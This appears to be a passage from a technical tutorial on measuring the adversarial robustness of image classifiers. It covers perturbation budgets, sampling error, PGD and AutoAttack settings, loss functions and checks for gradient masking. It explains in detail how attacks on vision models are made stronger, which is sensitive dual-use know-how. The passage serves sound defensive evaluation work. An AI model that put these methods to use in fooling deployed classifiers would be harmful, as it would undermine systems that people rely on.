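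If a single number is needed, one option is the median smallest perturbation, which is the budget at which attacked accuracy falls to 50%. For the MNIST network, PGD accuracy crosses 50% between budgets of 0.10 and 0.15, and linear interpolation gives a median of about 0.13. The median can also distinguish a network with a median of 1/255 from one with a median of 4/255, even when both have zero accuracy at a larger fixed budget.

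The median still depends on the attack. FGSM results for the same MNIST network put it at about 0.17. In *Accurate, reliable and fast robustness evaluation* (2019), an adversarially trained MNIST network had a median L2 distance of 3.24 under an established attack and 1.15 under the paper's new one. Both figures are upper bounds on the true median, so the first was too high by a factor of at least 2.8.

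For its L-infinity tests, the same paper set the budget separately for each model, so that the best attack left about 50% accuracy. This works well for comparing attacks, because it leaves room for differences between strong and weak ones to show. Comparing models would require looking at the budget each one needed, since their accuracies would all be about 50%.

### Minimum-norm attacks and the area under the curve

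An attack like PGD, which works within a fixed budget, has to run again for each point on the curve. A minimum-norm attack can produce the whole curve from one run, because it returns a distance for every image. As before, $d(x)$ is the distance the attack found for image $x$, and it is 0 if the classifier was wrong from the start. Attacked accuracy at budget $\varepsilon$ is then the share of images with $d(x) > \varepsilon$:

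$$\rho(\varepsilon) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{x} \mathbb{1}\big[d(x) > \varepsilon\big].$$

Suppose five images have distances of 0, 0.01, 0.02, 0.05 and 0.09. At a budget of 0.03, the classifier still labels two of the five correctly, so the attacked accuracy is 40%. The median distance is 0.02.

Scionis and colleagues summarise the curve by the area under it. Each image adds a strip of height $1/n$ from zero to that image's distance, so the area is the average distance. In the example it is 0.034. For the MNIST network, joining the PGD results with straight lines gives an area of about 0.13, close to the median.

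To rank defences, Scionis and colleagues take the largest distance any model in their collection achieves on each image, and average those distances. A defence's score, the Defense Optimality Index, is its average distance divided by this average of the largest distances. A score of 100% would mean the defence did at least as well as every other model on every image. The index depends on which models are in the collection, so adding a strong new defence can lower the other defences' scores.

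*Adversarial Frontiers* justifies this approach by showing that the accuracy curves of two defences can cross as the budget grows. At the usual L2 budget of 0.5 on CIFAR-10, a defence trained only against L-infinity changes scores 70.3%, while one trained against L1, L2 and L-infinity changes together scores 58.9%. At larger budgets the second defence overtakes the first. The second also has a slightly larger average distance, with an index of 60.4% against 59.5%. Which defence is better depends on how large a change the user expects an attacker to make.

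Crossings like this make rankings unstable. When Scionis and colleagues reran AutoAttack at ten budgets, 17 of their 20 CIFAR-10 defences moved at least five places under the L2 norm, and all ten of their ImageNet models moved at least two places under the L-infinity norm. But small differences in score can cause these moves. At an L2 budget of 0.5, six of the CIFAR-10 defences score between 64.2% and 67.3% under AutoAttack, so one of them could move five places by gaining about three points. Even smaller differences can change the order near the ends of the range, where scores bunch together.

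The choice of norm can matter just as much. The defence that ranks first of the 20 under L-infinity ranks sixteenth under L2. Reporting the median or the area doesn't help, because each describes robustness in one norm at a time.

Scionis and colleagues also use the curves to save computation. They attack a new defence with a budget of 4,000 passes through the network per image and compare its curve with that of an established defence after 12,000. If the new curve is already lower everywhere, they reject the new defence, since further attacks could only lower it more. This ranks the two defences under their set of attacks but doesn't settle which is truly more robust, because the established defence's curve is also only an upper bound on its robustness, and a different attack might lower it further. They acknowledge that all their attacks rely on gradients, so the method can't faithfully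 evaluate a defence that hides or distorts gradients.

### How large a budget still makes sense

If the attacker's budget is too large, a wrong label may not show a weakness in the classifier. Colour values run from 0 to 1, so none is more than 0.5 from the midpoint. With an L-infinity budget of 0.5 or more, the attacker can therefore turn every image into the same plain grey one. The classifier must give that image a single label, which is correct for only one class. On a test set with ten equally common classes, no defence can have a true robust accuracy above 10%.

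The same reasoning applies to any two images from different classes. If the attacker can reach the midpoint from both, the classifier's label for that point must be wrong for at least one of them. Carlini and colleagues note that the median L2 distance from an MNIST digit to the most similar image with a different label is less than 9. Any claim that a defence has a median robustness above that distance must be mistaken.

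A perturbation too small to turn an image grey can still make it unrecognisable to people. According to Carlini and colleagues, L-infinity noise of 0.2 makes most CIFAR-10 images unrecognisable. The usual CIFAR-10 budget of 0.031 is far below that.

A large change can also alter a picture's true class. With enough L2 budget, an attacker could add the strokes that turn a 3 into an 8. A classifier that then answered "8" would be right, but the evaluation would count the answer as an error. Suya and colleagues point out that the black-box evaluations they reviewed assume the true class stays the same, which is reasonable only at small budgets.

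The area under a robustness curve gives equal weight to equal ranges of budget, whether the changes are invisible or make the images unrecognisable. An evaluator can avoid this by stopping the curve at the largest budget that leaves the true class intact, which is equivalent to capping each image's distance at that budget before averaging.

### How many images to attack

Strong attacks are slow, so evaluators often use a sample of the test set. Croce and Hein's 27.6% for the ImageNet network comes from 1,000 images. If $a$ is the attacked accuracy and $n$ the number of images chosen at random, the 95% margin of error is approximately

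$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{a(1-a)}{n}}.$$

With $a = 0.276$ and $n = 1{,}000$, this comes to 0.028, or 2.8 percentage points either way. A different random sample could easily have given 25% or 30%. Reducing the margin to one point would take about 7,700 images.

A weak attack can only make a classifier look more robust than it is, so the network's true robust accuracy on those 1,000 images is at most 27.6%. Sampling error can make it look more or less robust. The sample may have been unusually hard, so the network's robust accuracy over all images of the same kind could plausibly be as high as 30.4%.

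The formula is unreliable when accuracy is near zero. If a network gets none of 1,000 attacked images right, the formula gives a margin of zero, but the 95% upper limit on the network's accuracy is about 0.3%.

Rerunning the attack on the same test images doesn't measure sampling error. Hummel and colleagues ran PGD from five random starts at a budget of 0.15, using the same network and images each time, and accuracy ranged only from 32.36% to 32.54%. The sampling margin for 10,000 images at that accuracy is about 0.9 points, about five times that range.

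The evaluator should choose images the classifier wasn't trained on, and choose them before seeing any attack results. A sample of 1,000 is too small for conclusions about individual ImageNet classes, because it averages only one image for each of the 1,000 classes. The CIFAR-10 and ImageNet rankings by Scionis and colleagues also use 1,000 images per model, which is another reason not to give much weight to a gap of two or three points.

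### Images the classifier already gets wrong

Papers differ in how they treat images the classifier gets wrong before any attack. Attacked accuracy counts them as errors. Carlini and colleagues note that many papers call an altered image adversarial only if the classifier labelled the original correctly, while some require only that the label changes.

The attack success rate usually leaves these images out. *Evaluating Adversarial Robustness on Document Image Classification* (2023) defines it as the number of images the attack turned from right to wrong, divided by the number that were right at first. If every initial error still counts as an error after the attack, then

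$$\text{attacked accuracy} = \text{clean accuracy} \times (1 - \text{attack success rate}).$$

The ImageNet network had a clean accuracy of 63.4% and an attacked accuracy of 27.6%, so the attack success rate was 56.5%. Subtracting the attacked accuracy from 100% gives 72.4%, which overstates the success rate because it counts the more than a third of images that the network got wrong before the attack. The success rate has a wider margin of error than either accuracy, about 3.9 points, because it is based on only the 634 images the network first classified correctly.

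Accuracy under attack and attack success rate can rank defences differently. In Croce and Hein's CIFAR-10 results at 8/255, the attack reduces one defence's accuracy from 78.91% to 34.95% and another's from 89.98% to 36.64%. The second classifies more images correctly under attack, but the first looks more robust by attack success rate (55.7% versus 59.3%) because it had fewer correct answers to lose.

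Some papers define "attack success rate" in another way. Wang and colleagues divide all the errors on attacked images by the number of attacked images, including errors the target would have made anyway. In their transfer tests, adding momentum to the repeated FGSM steps raised the success rate from 7.5% to 14.5% on the vision transformer, but only from 39.7% to 40.6% on an adversarially trained network. Most of that 40% is probably ordinary error, since adversarially trained ImageNet networks tend to have low clean accuracy. The figures therefore don't show that the adversarially trained network is far easier to attack than the transformer. An evaluator should report clean accuracy, attacked accuracy and the number of images, so that readers can work out the success rate under the usual definition.

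## Running an attack strong enough to be informative

After choosing the threat model, the budget and the images, the evaluator has to search the allowed changes thoroughly enough for a failed attack to be evidence of robustness. Most evaluations of image classifiers use PGD (projected gradient descent) or an attack derived from it. PGD's main settings are the number of steps, the number of restarts, the step size and the loss. A bad choice of loss alone can make the attack miss nearly all of a network's adversarial examples.

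### PGD step by step

Mądry and colleagues argued in 2017 that PGD was about as strong as any attack that relies on gradients could be. Each step of the attack is a small FGSM step followed by a correction:

$$x^{(t+1)} = \Pi\Big(x^{(t)} + \alpha\,\operatorname{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^{(t)}, y)\big)\Big).$$

Here $\alpha$ is the step size, and $\Pi$ is the projection, which moves a point outside the allowed region to the nearest point inside it. Under an L-infinity budget, the projection cuts any change to a pixel value that is larger than $\varepsilon$ back to $\varepsilon$. Under an L2 budget, the attack steps along the gradient itself, scaled to a fixed length, and the projection shrinks the whole change if its norm exceeds the budget.

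In pseudocode, with $R$ restarts of $T$ steps each:

```
for each test image x with label y:
    broken = (classifier(x) != y)
    repeat R times, unless broken:
        z = x + random change, each entry between -eps and +eps
        z = clip(z, 0, 1)
        repeat T times, unless broken:
            g = gradient of L(theta, z, y) with respect to z
            z = z + alpha * sign(g)
            z = clip(z, x - eps, x + eps)    # projection
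            z = clip(z, 0, 1)                # valid pixel values
            broken = (classifier(z) != y)
attacked accuracy = share of images not broken
```

The code checks the label after every step because a later step can undo an error.

A classifier with two inputs is enough to show what these lines do. Let its score be

$$s(x) = 0.08 + 10\,(x_1 - 0.63)(x_2 - 0.06),$$

with a positive score giving the correct label. The loss rises as the score falls. The image is $(0.60, 0.05)$, with a score of 0.083, and the budget is 0.10. The attacker can therefore move $x_1$ between 0.50 and 0.70, and $x_2$ between 0 and 0.15, since pixel values can't be negative.

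At the original image, the score falls if either input rises, so FGSM raises both by the full budget and lands on $(0.70, 0.15)$. The score there is 0.143, so the attack has made the classifier more secure in the right answer. PGD with a step size of 0.04 does better, but only on its second attempt:

| | First run | Score | Second run | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random start | (0.66, 0.03) | 0.071 | (0.57, 0.09) | 0.062 |
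| After one step | (0.70, 0.00) | 0.038 | (0.53, 0.13) | 0.010 |
| After two steps | (0.70, 0.00) | 0.038 | (0.50, 0.15) | −0.037 |

In the first run, the gradient step raises $x_1$ and lowers $x_2$, reaching $(0.70, -0.01)$. This point is within the budget but isn't a valid image, so clipping changes the second value to 0. The next step moves further in the same direction, but projection and clipping bring the point back to where it was, so more steps wouldn't help. The second run starts from a different point and moves toward the opposite corner. Its second step reaches $(0.49, 0.17)$, and projection returns it to $(0.50, 0.15)$, where the label is wrong. The evaluator counts the image as broken even though the first run failed.

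The step size also affects whether the attack succeeds. If PGD starts from the original image instead of a random point, steps of 0.04 move it back and forth forever between that image and $(0.64, 0.09)$. With steps of 0.02, it causes a misclassification on the fifth step.

### What more effort bought in 2017

Mądry and colleagues attacked their adversarially trained MNIST network, which had a clean accuracy of 98.8%, using PGD with a budget of 0.3 and a step size of 0.01.

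| Attack | Gradients per image, at most | Attacked accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 1 | 95.6% |
| PGD, 40 steps | 40 | 93.2% |
| PGD, 100 steps | 100 | 91.8% |
| PGD, 40 steps, 20 restarts | 800 | 90.4% |
| PGD, 100 steps, 20 restarts | 2,000 | 89.3% |

Every row uses the same weights and test images, yet the estimate drops by 3.9 points between the PGD run that uses the least compute and the one that uses the most. Some of the gain from 100 steps may come from the small step size. A black pixel needs 30 steps of 0.01 to move from 0 to the limit of 0.3, which leaves a 40-step run only 10 steps to change direction.

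The restarts helped even though PGD seemed to reach about the same loss wherever it started. Mądry and colleagues restarted it 100,000 times on each of five images per dataset and found that the final losses clustered tightly, with no extreme outliers. They conjectured that attacks using only gradients would not find points with much higher loss. But a slightly higher loss can be enough to make the classifier mislabel an image close to the decision boundary.

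These numbers are out of date, and 40 steps of PGD would be a poor evaluation today. In 2020, Croce and Hein attacked a version of the network with a clean accuracy of 98.53% and reduced its accuracy to 88.50%. Square Attack, which uses no gradients, reduced it to 88.56% by itself. AutoAttack's best gradient-based attack reduced it only to 90.57%, and another version of PGD they tried with five restarts reduced it to 89.75%. Square Attack's lead is compatible with the conjecture, which didn't cover attacks that use no gradients. But it shows that an attack can be close to the best of its kind and still miss errors that another kind finds.

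### Why cross-entropy can fail

Let $z_i$ be the network's raw score for class $i$, usually called a logit. The softmax function turns logits into probabilities, $p_i = e^{z_i} / \sum_j e^{z_j}$, so the cross-entropy loss is

$$L = -\log p_y = -z_y + \log \sum_j e^{z_j}.$$

Differentiating with respect to the image gives

$$\nabla_x L = (p_y - 1)\,\nabla_x z_y + \sum_{i \ne y} p_i\,\nabla_x z_i.$$

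If the network is very confident in the correct class, $p_y$ is close to 1 and every other $p_i$ is close to 0. Every term in the gradient then has a factor close to zero, so the gradient nearly vanishes.

PGD uses only the sign of the gradient, so a small gradient does no harm unless rounding turns it into zero. Ordinary 32-bit arithmetic stores $p_y$ as exactly 1 once the correct logit leads all the others by more than about 17. The factor $p_y - 1$ is then zero, and the gradient loses the term that lowers the correct class's score. By a lead of about 104, the other probabilities also round to zero, so the whole gradient is zero and PGD never leaves its starting point. In 16-bit arithmetic, which saves time and memory, $p_y$ rounds to 1 at a lead of about 8.

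A network can reach such a lead without being more robust, since multiplying all its logits by 10 makes every lead ten times larger and changes none of its predictions. Croce and Hein showed this on a CIFAR-10 defence with a clean accuracy of 81.30%. Nearly all of its gradient entries were zero, and an attack using cross-entropy left its accuracy at 79.67%. Dividing the logits by a constant made PGD work much better, and the full AutoAttack reduced the accuracy to 40.22%.

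The margin loss avoids the probabilities altogether:

$$L_{\text{margin}} = \max_{i \ne y} z_i - z_y.$$

It is positive exactly when the label is wrong. Its gradient is the gradient of the strongest rival's logit minus that of the correct logit, with no factor that shrinks as confidence grows. Its size still depends on the scale of the logits, though, so Croce and Hein proposed the difference-of-logits-ratio loss, or DLR:

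$$L_{\text{DLR}} = -\frac{z_y - \max_{i \ne y} z_i}{z_{\pi_1} - z_{\pi_3}},$$

where $z_{\pi_1}$ and $z_{\pi_3}$ are the largest and third-largest logits. Suppose the logits are 20, 12 and 4, with the correct class first. The margin loss is −8, the DLR loss is −0.5 and the cross-entropy is about 0.0003. If the network multiplies its logits by 10, the margin loss becomes −80 and the cross-entropy rounds to zero, but the DLR loss is still −0.5.

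Croce and Hein compared the losses on 43 networks trained to resist L-infinity changes. With their improved version of PGD, average accuracy under attack was 54.00% with cross-entropy, 49.46% with the margin loss and 48.53% with DLR. With the best conventional version of PGD, it was 54.84%, 50.42% and 50.47%. Replacing cross-entropy with either of the other losses lowered measured accuracy by about four or five points, while improving the way PGD chose its steps lowered it by about one or two. Under L2 budgets, the choice of loss made little difference.

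No single loss gives the strongest attack on every network. Yu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Analysis of Relative Errors in Gradient Computations for Adversarial Attacks*, ran 100 steps of PGD on a small CIFAR-10 network trained with a fast form of adversarial training. The attack reduced accuracy to 45.75% with the cross-entropy loss, 45.81% with the margin loss and 46.89% with DLR. AutoAttack reduced it to 43.21%.

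### The four parts of AutoAttack

Croce and Hein designed AutoAttack so that evaluators wouldn't have to tune an attack for every new defence. It consists of two versions of PGD, a minimum-norm attack called FAB, and Square Attack.

Both versions of PGD use Auto-PGD, which sets its own step size. It starts with steps of $2\varepsilon$, enough to cross the entire allowed range at once, and then reviews its progress at fixed checkpoints. In a run of 100 steps, these come after steps 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99. At each checkpoint, the attack halves the step size if either of two conditions holds:

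- fewer than 75% of the steps since the last checkpoint raised the loss;
- the attack didn't halve the step size at the last checkpoint, and the highest loss found so far hasn't improved since then.

After halving the step size, the attack continues from the best point it has found. It explores the region with large early steps, then refines the best point with smaller ones. Halving also deals with cycles like the one in the two-input example. Auto-PGD also adds momentum by combining 75% of each new step with 25% of the previous move.

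AutoAttack runs Auto-PGD once with cross-entropy, for 100 steps. It then runs it with a targeted DLR loss, which pushes the image towards a chosen wrong class $t$:

$$L_{\text{targeted}} = \frac{2\,(z_t - z_y)}{2z_{\pi_1} - z_{\pi_3} - z_{\pi_4}}.$$

Targeted DLR needs a different denominator from ordinary DLR. If the target were the third-ranked class, the original denominator would make the loss exactly −1 everywhere near the image, so the attack would have no gradient to follow. The new denominator needs at least four classes, so a two-class spam filter requires another loss.

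The targeted attack tries the nine wrong classes with the highest scores on the original image, for 100 steps each. An untargeted attack pushes towards whichever wrong class currently scores highest and may never try one that would have worked. On CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, the targeted attack reduced accuracy further than the untargeted attack on 35 of 36 networks, in one case to 35.93% rather than 48.41%. The comparison slightly favours the targeted attack, which had nine runs while the untargeted attack had five. On MNIST, the untargeted attack usually did better.

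AutoAttack counts FAB as successful if the smallest change FAB finds fits the budget. At each step, FAB treats the boundary between the correct class and a target class as flat and moves towards it. FAB uses the same number of targets and steps as the targeted PGD attack. An untargeted FAB would need the gradient of every class's score at every step, which would take too much memory and time with ImageNet's 1,000 classes.

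Square Attack randomly changes square patches of the image, using up to 5,000 queries, and keeps the changes that help the attack. It can succeed where misleading gradients cause the other three attacks to fail.

### Keeping the worst result for each image

In *Efficient Robustness Evaluation via Constraint Relaxation* (AAAI 2025), Pan, Wu and colleagues measured each part separately on the adversarially trained WideResNet-28-10 that RobustBench lists at 67.31%. A forward pass runs the network once, and a backward pass computes a gradient. The numbers of passes are averages per test image.

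| Attack | Attacked accuracy | Forward passes | Backward passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Auto-PGD, cross-entropy | 70.05% | 378 | 377 |
| Auto-PGD, targeted DLR | 67.35% | 646 | 639 |
| FAB, targeted | 67.81% | 1,292 | 636 |
| Square Attack | 73.73% | 3,862 | 0 |
| AutoAttack | 67.31% | 5,338 | 1,322 |

(The cross-entropy attack must have used several restarts here, since a single 100-step run couldn't take 378 passes.)

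An image counts as robust under AutoAttack only if all four attacks fail on it, so the combined accuracy is lower than the accuracy under the strongest attack alone whenever another attack succeeds on an image where the strongest one failed. On this network, that happened for only four of 10,000 images, so the targeted DLR attack alone would have given almost the same accuracy with far less computation.

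On other networks, the difference is large. For one CIFAR-10 defence in Croce and Hein's tests, the four attacks left accuracies of 59.09%, 33.61%, 31.19% and 64.22%. FAB was the strongest, at 31.19%, but the four together left 29.35%, because the other three broke 184 images that FAB missed. For another defence, FAB broke no images, targeted DLR left 32.34%, Square Attack left 20.44%, and the combination left 18.50%.

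An evaluator can't tell in advance which attack will fail on a new defence. On the networks Croce and Hein tested, the cross-entropy attack was up to 89 points behind the best of the four attacks, Square Attack up to 70, and FAB up to 59. Targeted DLR was never more than 12 points behind, so it is the safest choice for an evaluator who can run only one attack.

### Faster attacks and slightly lower scores

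*Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026) describes AutoAttack as still the standard tool of RobustBench. AutoAttack's main drawback is its long running time. Pan and colleagues report that evaluating the top two CIFAR-10 models on RobustBench takes about 115 and 177 hours on one V100 graphics processor.

Letting a program choose the attacks can save time. AutoAE, from *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles* (Liu, Peng and Tang, 2022), builds an ensemble from a pool of candidate attacks. It repeatedly adds the attack and step count that break the most new images per extra step. It stops when no candidate helps or the total would exceed 1,000 steps.

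Adding an attack to a larger set never breaks more new images than adding it to a smaller one. Liu and colleagues use this to prove that the set built by this greedy method achieves at least $1 - 1/e$, or about 63%, of the best success rate possible with the same pool and number of steps. The guarantee is loose and covers only the network and images used to build the set. How well the set works on other networks matters more in practice. Liu and colleagues built one set for L-infinity and one for L2, using two older CIFAR-10 networks, and ran them unchanged on 45 leading defences. They got the lowest accuracy yet known for 29 of them, but the improvements were small. For 17 of the 20 CIFAR-10 defences tested at 8/255, accuracy was less than 0.1 points lower than under AutoAttack, and the largest difference was 0.46 points.

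Pan and colleagues instead let the search leave the allowed region temporarily. Their Constraint Relaxation attack works in blocks of 30 steps. With a budget of 8/255, the first block allows changes of up to 12/255 for ten steps and then returns to 8/255, except for one step at 4/255 that pulls the image back towards the original. The extra allowance halves with each block. After every step, the attack clips a copy of the image to the real budget and checks the label on that copy, so it counts only errors that occur within the budget.

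The attack left a lower accuracy than AutoAttack on 95 of 105 networks, using on average 38 times fewer forward passes and 16 times fewer backward passes. On the top CIFAR-10 model, it left 73.59% accuracy with the limit relaxed and 73.71% without relaxation, the same as AutoAttack. Relaxing the limit seems to explain the slightly lower accuracy, but probably not the smaller number of passes. Much of that reduction must come from other features, such as stopping as soon as an image is misclassified and retrying only the images that came close to being misclassified.

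Luck doesn't explain all the extra errors. On another WideResNet, the attack fooled the classifier on 18 images where AutoAttack had failed. Pan and colleagues reran AutoAttack on those images with 100 different random seeds, and it failed on ten of them every time.

Better losses have also made single attacks stronger. Yu and colleagues' T-MIFPE loss uses cross-entropy but rescales the logits at every step so that the gap between the top two has a fixed size, chosen to keep the rounding error small. On the defence whose gradients were almost all zero, 100 steps with this loss reduced accuracy to 40.12%, compared with 79.12% for ordinary cross-entropy.

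On a large adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network, T-MIFPE reduced accuracy to 65.95%, close to AutoAttack's 65.87%. Yu and colleagues compared T-MIFPE's 100 steps with 4,900 for AutoAttack, but this overstates the saving in computation because many of AutoAttack's steps need no backward pass. On what appears to be the same network, Pan and colleagues counted 5,055 forward passes and only 1,253 backward passes for AutoAttack. A single gradient attack can still miss many adversarial examples. On a CIFAR-10 network trained by another method, T-MIFPE reduced accuracy to 47.05% and AutoAttack to 39.76%.

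*Towards Million-Scale Adversarial Robustness Evaluation With Stronger Individual Attacks* (Xie, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) introduces the Probability Margin Attack (PMA), whose loss is the highest wrong-class probability minus the true-class probability, $\max_{i \ne y} p_i - p_y$. PMA uses only one of the two probabilities in its first steps, then switches to the full difference. On top-ranked defences, it came within 0.4 points of AutoAttack in about 3% of the time. PMA+, which adds targeted Auto-PGD, left a lower accuracy than AutoAttack on all 29 networks in about a quarter of the time.

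However, PMA reintroduces the weakness that the margin loss was meant to fix. When $p_y$ is close to 1, the gradient of the probability difference vanishes, as the cross-entropy gradient does. This seems not to have mattered when Xie and colleagues tested PMA on leading adversarially trained models, but it could matter a great deal on an unfamiliar defence with very large logits.

The WideResNet that RobustBench lists at 67.31% appears in several of these papers, so the attacks can be compared on the same weights:

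| Attack | Attacked accuracy |
|---|---|
| PGD, cross-entropy, 100 steps | 70.31% |
| PGD, margin loss, 100 steps | 68.22% |
| PMA | 67.33% |
| AutoAttack | 67.31% |
| Constraint Relaxation | 67.21% |
| PMA+ | 67.20% |
| PMA and 16 other attacks combined | 67.20% |
| AutoAttack and Constraint Relaxation combined | 67.16% |

Replacing cross-entropy with the margin loss lowers the estimate by about two points. The attacks developed since AutoAttack together lower it by another 0.15 points, or 15 images. For networks like this one, the main benefit of the newer attacks is speed. An evaluator who once had time to run AutoAttack on only 1,000 images may now be able to attack the whole test set, which improves the accuracy of the result more than lowering the estimate by a tenth of a point.

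Other options also limit computation. *Margin-Drop Coordinates for Cross-Budget Robustness Evaluation* (2026) describes the Minimum-Margin Attack as a reliable method that needs much less computation, and the minimum-norm ensembles of Scionis and colleagues work within a set number of queries.

### When to stop

Since more effort can only lower attacked accuracy, an evaluator should keep adding effort until the figure stops falling. A sensible order is:

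1. Run PGD with the margin or DLR loss, and double the number of steps until doubling makes no real difference.
2. Add random restarts on the images that are still unbroken.
3. Add attacks that work differently, including a targeted attack, another loss and a search without gradients.
4. Stop when a full round of these extra attacks breaks almost nothing new.

How small a fall in accuracy counts as "almost nothing" depends on the comparison. A remaining fall of 0.1 points is irrelevant when testing whether one defence beats another by ten points, but it matters when two defences are 0.2 points apart.

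For the first check, *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* (2026) varies the number of PGD steps from 1 to 200 and checks that accuracy falls as the attack gets stronger. The accuracy curve must level off, but this shows only that more steps no longer help this particular attack. On a network whose gradients round to zero, PGD with cross-entropy gives a flat curve from the start because the image hardly moves. Croce and Hein also found that the loss usually levels off after a few steps of ordinary PGD, so a large number of steps does not by itself show that an attack is strong.

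One added attack that finds no new misclassifications is not enough reason to stop either. Xie and colleagues added attacks one at a time against a CIFAR-10 defence that had 68.06% accuracy under AutoAttack. Accuracy was 67.58% after the first five. The sixth, PGD with cross-entropy, caused no new misclassifications. The seventh, PGD with the DLR loss, caused 11 more, and the tenth caused another 14. After 17 attacks, accuracy was 67.07%, almost one percentage point below AutoAttack's figure.

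Few evaluators can run 17 attacks, and a weaker evaluation is acceptable if they report how they weakened it. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) uses AutoAttack without FAB, reduces the number of steps from 100 to 40 and attacks a fixed quarter of the CIFAR test images. It reports all three changes and acknowledges that some borderline images will survive as a result. Using 2,500 images instead of 10,000 also doubles the sampling error, to about two percentage points either way at an accuracy of 50%.

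A report of the result should therefore list every attack with its loss, step size, number of steps and restarts, and targets, along with the number of images and the average number of forward and backward passes. It should also give the accuracy after each attack was added, so readers can see whether it was still falling when the evaluator stopped.

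## Checking whether a high score is real

High accuracy under attack may mean that the classifier is robust or only that the attack failed, and running the attack for longer doesn't always show which. A score near zero, which standard-trained models usually get, needs little checking.

### How a vulnerable classifier can defeat an attack

The earlier linear classifier with three inputs computes the score $x_1 - 2x_2 + 0.5x_3 + 0.7$ and predicts class A when the score is positive. At the input $(0.75, 0.5, 0.5)$, an attacker had to change each value by slightly more than 0.2 to flip the prediction. If the classifier first rounds every input to the nearest quarter, tiny changes to this input no longer affect the score, so the gradient is zero. FGSM and PGD started from that input never move, whatever the budget, so an evaluator would report that the classifier is very robust.

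Rounding has made the classifier easier to fool. The input $(0.62, 0.63, 0.37)$, which differs by only 0.13 in each value, rounds to $(0.5, 0.75, 0.25)$, which gives a score of −0.175 and a wrong prediction.

This is gradient masking, and *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) describes several ways a defence can cause it. Operations with no usable derivative, such as rounding, make the gradient zero or undefined. Numerical problems can do the same, as when a very confident network's cross-entropy gradient rounds to zero. Randomness at prediction time changes the gradient each time the attack computes it, so any single gradient may point the wrong way. Long computations, such as a loop that cleans up the image before classifying it, can make the gradient vanish or explode.

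Athalye and colleagues note that some defences break gradient-based attacks by accident. A model with no defence can also do this, for example if its logits are very large or if the software around it compresses each image before the model classifies it. Models built from decision trees have no useful gradients because their outputs change only in jumps.

### Two rounds of re-evaluation

Gradient masking has led many researchers to overestimate their own defences. Athalye and colleagues attacked nine defences from papers accepted at ICLR 2018, a leading machine-learning conference. Seven relied on obfuscated gradients, and six of these had an accuracy of 9% or less under attacks that stayed within the original threat models. The adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues kept an accuracy of 47%, and Athalye and colleagues found no sign of gradient masking in it.

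In 2020, Croce and Hein re-evaluated 49 deterministic models with AutoAttack and found lower accuracy than published for all but one. The median loss was about four points, but 13 models lost more than 10. Most of the original attacks had therefore been somewhat too weak, and a minority had failed badly. For the one exception, the original paper had used a version of PGD with 180 restarts of 200 steps, and AutoAttack came within 0.03 points of the published figure. These results describe the field before AutoAttack became a routine test.

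Two of the 49 models, one by Atzmon and colleagues and one by Pang and colleagues, show what a failed attack looks like. The network by Mądry and colleagues serves as a comparison. All three are CIFAR-10 networks, attacked with a perturbation budget of about 8/255.

| | Atzmon | Pang | Mądry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean accuracy | 81.30% | 93.52% | 87.14% |
| Auto-PGD, cross-entropy | 79.67% | 89.48% | 44.75% |
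| Auto-PGD, targeted DLR | 41.16% | 0.00% | 44.28% |
| FAB, targeted | 40.73% | 0.00% | 44.75% |
| Square Attack | 47.99% | 35.82% | 53.10% |
| AutoAttack | 40.22% | 0.00% | 44.04% |
| Accuracy in the original paper | 43.17% | 31.4% | 47.04% |

On the Atzmon network, the cross-entropy attack broke only 163 of the 8,130 images that the network had classified correctly, while Square Attack, which uses no gradients, broke 3,331. On the Pang network, the cross-entropy attack broke 404 images, Square Attack 5,770, and the targeted DLR attack all 9,352. On the Mądry network, the three gradient-based attacks scored within half a point of each other and Square Attack was more than eight points behind them, which is the normal pattern when gradients are useful.

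The original papers did not rely on the weakest attack in the table. Atzmon and colleagues reported a figure only three points too high. Pang and colleagues reported 31.4% for a network that fails on every image, though this was much closer to the true figure than the result of the cross-entropy attack.

### Comparing one attack with another

Athalye and colleagues list five warning signs of gradient masking. In each case, an attack does worse than another that should be no stronger.

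**Black-box attacks beat white-box attacks.** A white-box attacker can do everything a black-box attacker can, so if accuracy is lower under the black-box Square Attack, the gradient-based attacks missed some adversarial examples. *Indicators of Attack Failure* (Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues, 2021) reports that RobustBench flags such evaluations as potentially flawed. But the flag doesn't show how much the attacks missed. On the MNIST network with a certified accuracy of 93.32%, accuracy was 93.97% under Square Attack and 94.88% under the best gradient-based attack. Since no attack within the certified limits could push accuracy below 93.32%, the gradient-based score was at most about 1.6 points too high.

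An attack that takes many steps should do better than the one-step FGSM, as PGD did on the adversarially trained MNIST network of Mądry and colleagues. If FGSM does better, the longer attack has probably become stuck.

**Accuracy stays high at very large budgets.** With an L-infinity budget of 1, the attacker can turn any image into any other, so a classifier that ever predicts more than one class has a true robust accuracy of zero. At 0.5, the attacker can turn every image the same grey, which limits accuracy to 10% on ten equally common classes, so an attack that leaves accuracy at 40% has failed.

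**A larger budget doesn't help the attack.** Every change allowed at a small budget is also allowed at a larger one. If a much larger budget barely lowers accuracy, and accuracy isn't already near zero, the attack is probably not exploiting the larger changes it is allowed.

**Random sampling can find errors that gradient attacks miss.** In the rounding example, a random change within a budget of 0.25 flips the prediction about once in 21 tries. A hundred tries would almost certainly find an error, while a gradient attack from the original input would find none. Athalye and colleagues suggest 100,000 or more samples. Finding no errors is still only weak evidence that none exist. Carlini and colleagues point out that a million random tests have less than a 0.1% chance of revealing a failure that occurs once in a billion tries.

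When Athalye and colleagues proposed these five signs, they warned that the list doesn't cover every case. Researchers later began to treat the absence of the signs as proof that a defence didn't mask its gradients. In *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) studied defences that inject random noise into the network and also concluded that the list is incomplete.

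### Looking inside a single attack

The evaluator can also examine how the loss and the image change while an attack runs. Pintor and colleagues automated six checks of this kind.

| Problem | Check | Usual remedy |
|---|---|---|
| The gradient is zero or can't be computed | Compute it on a few images | Use the logits, or approximate the faulty operation |
| The loss jumps between neighbouring points | Compare 100 points within an L2 distance of 0.001 | Average gradients over nearby points |
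| The attack finds an error and then undoes it | Check the label at every step | Keep the best image found |
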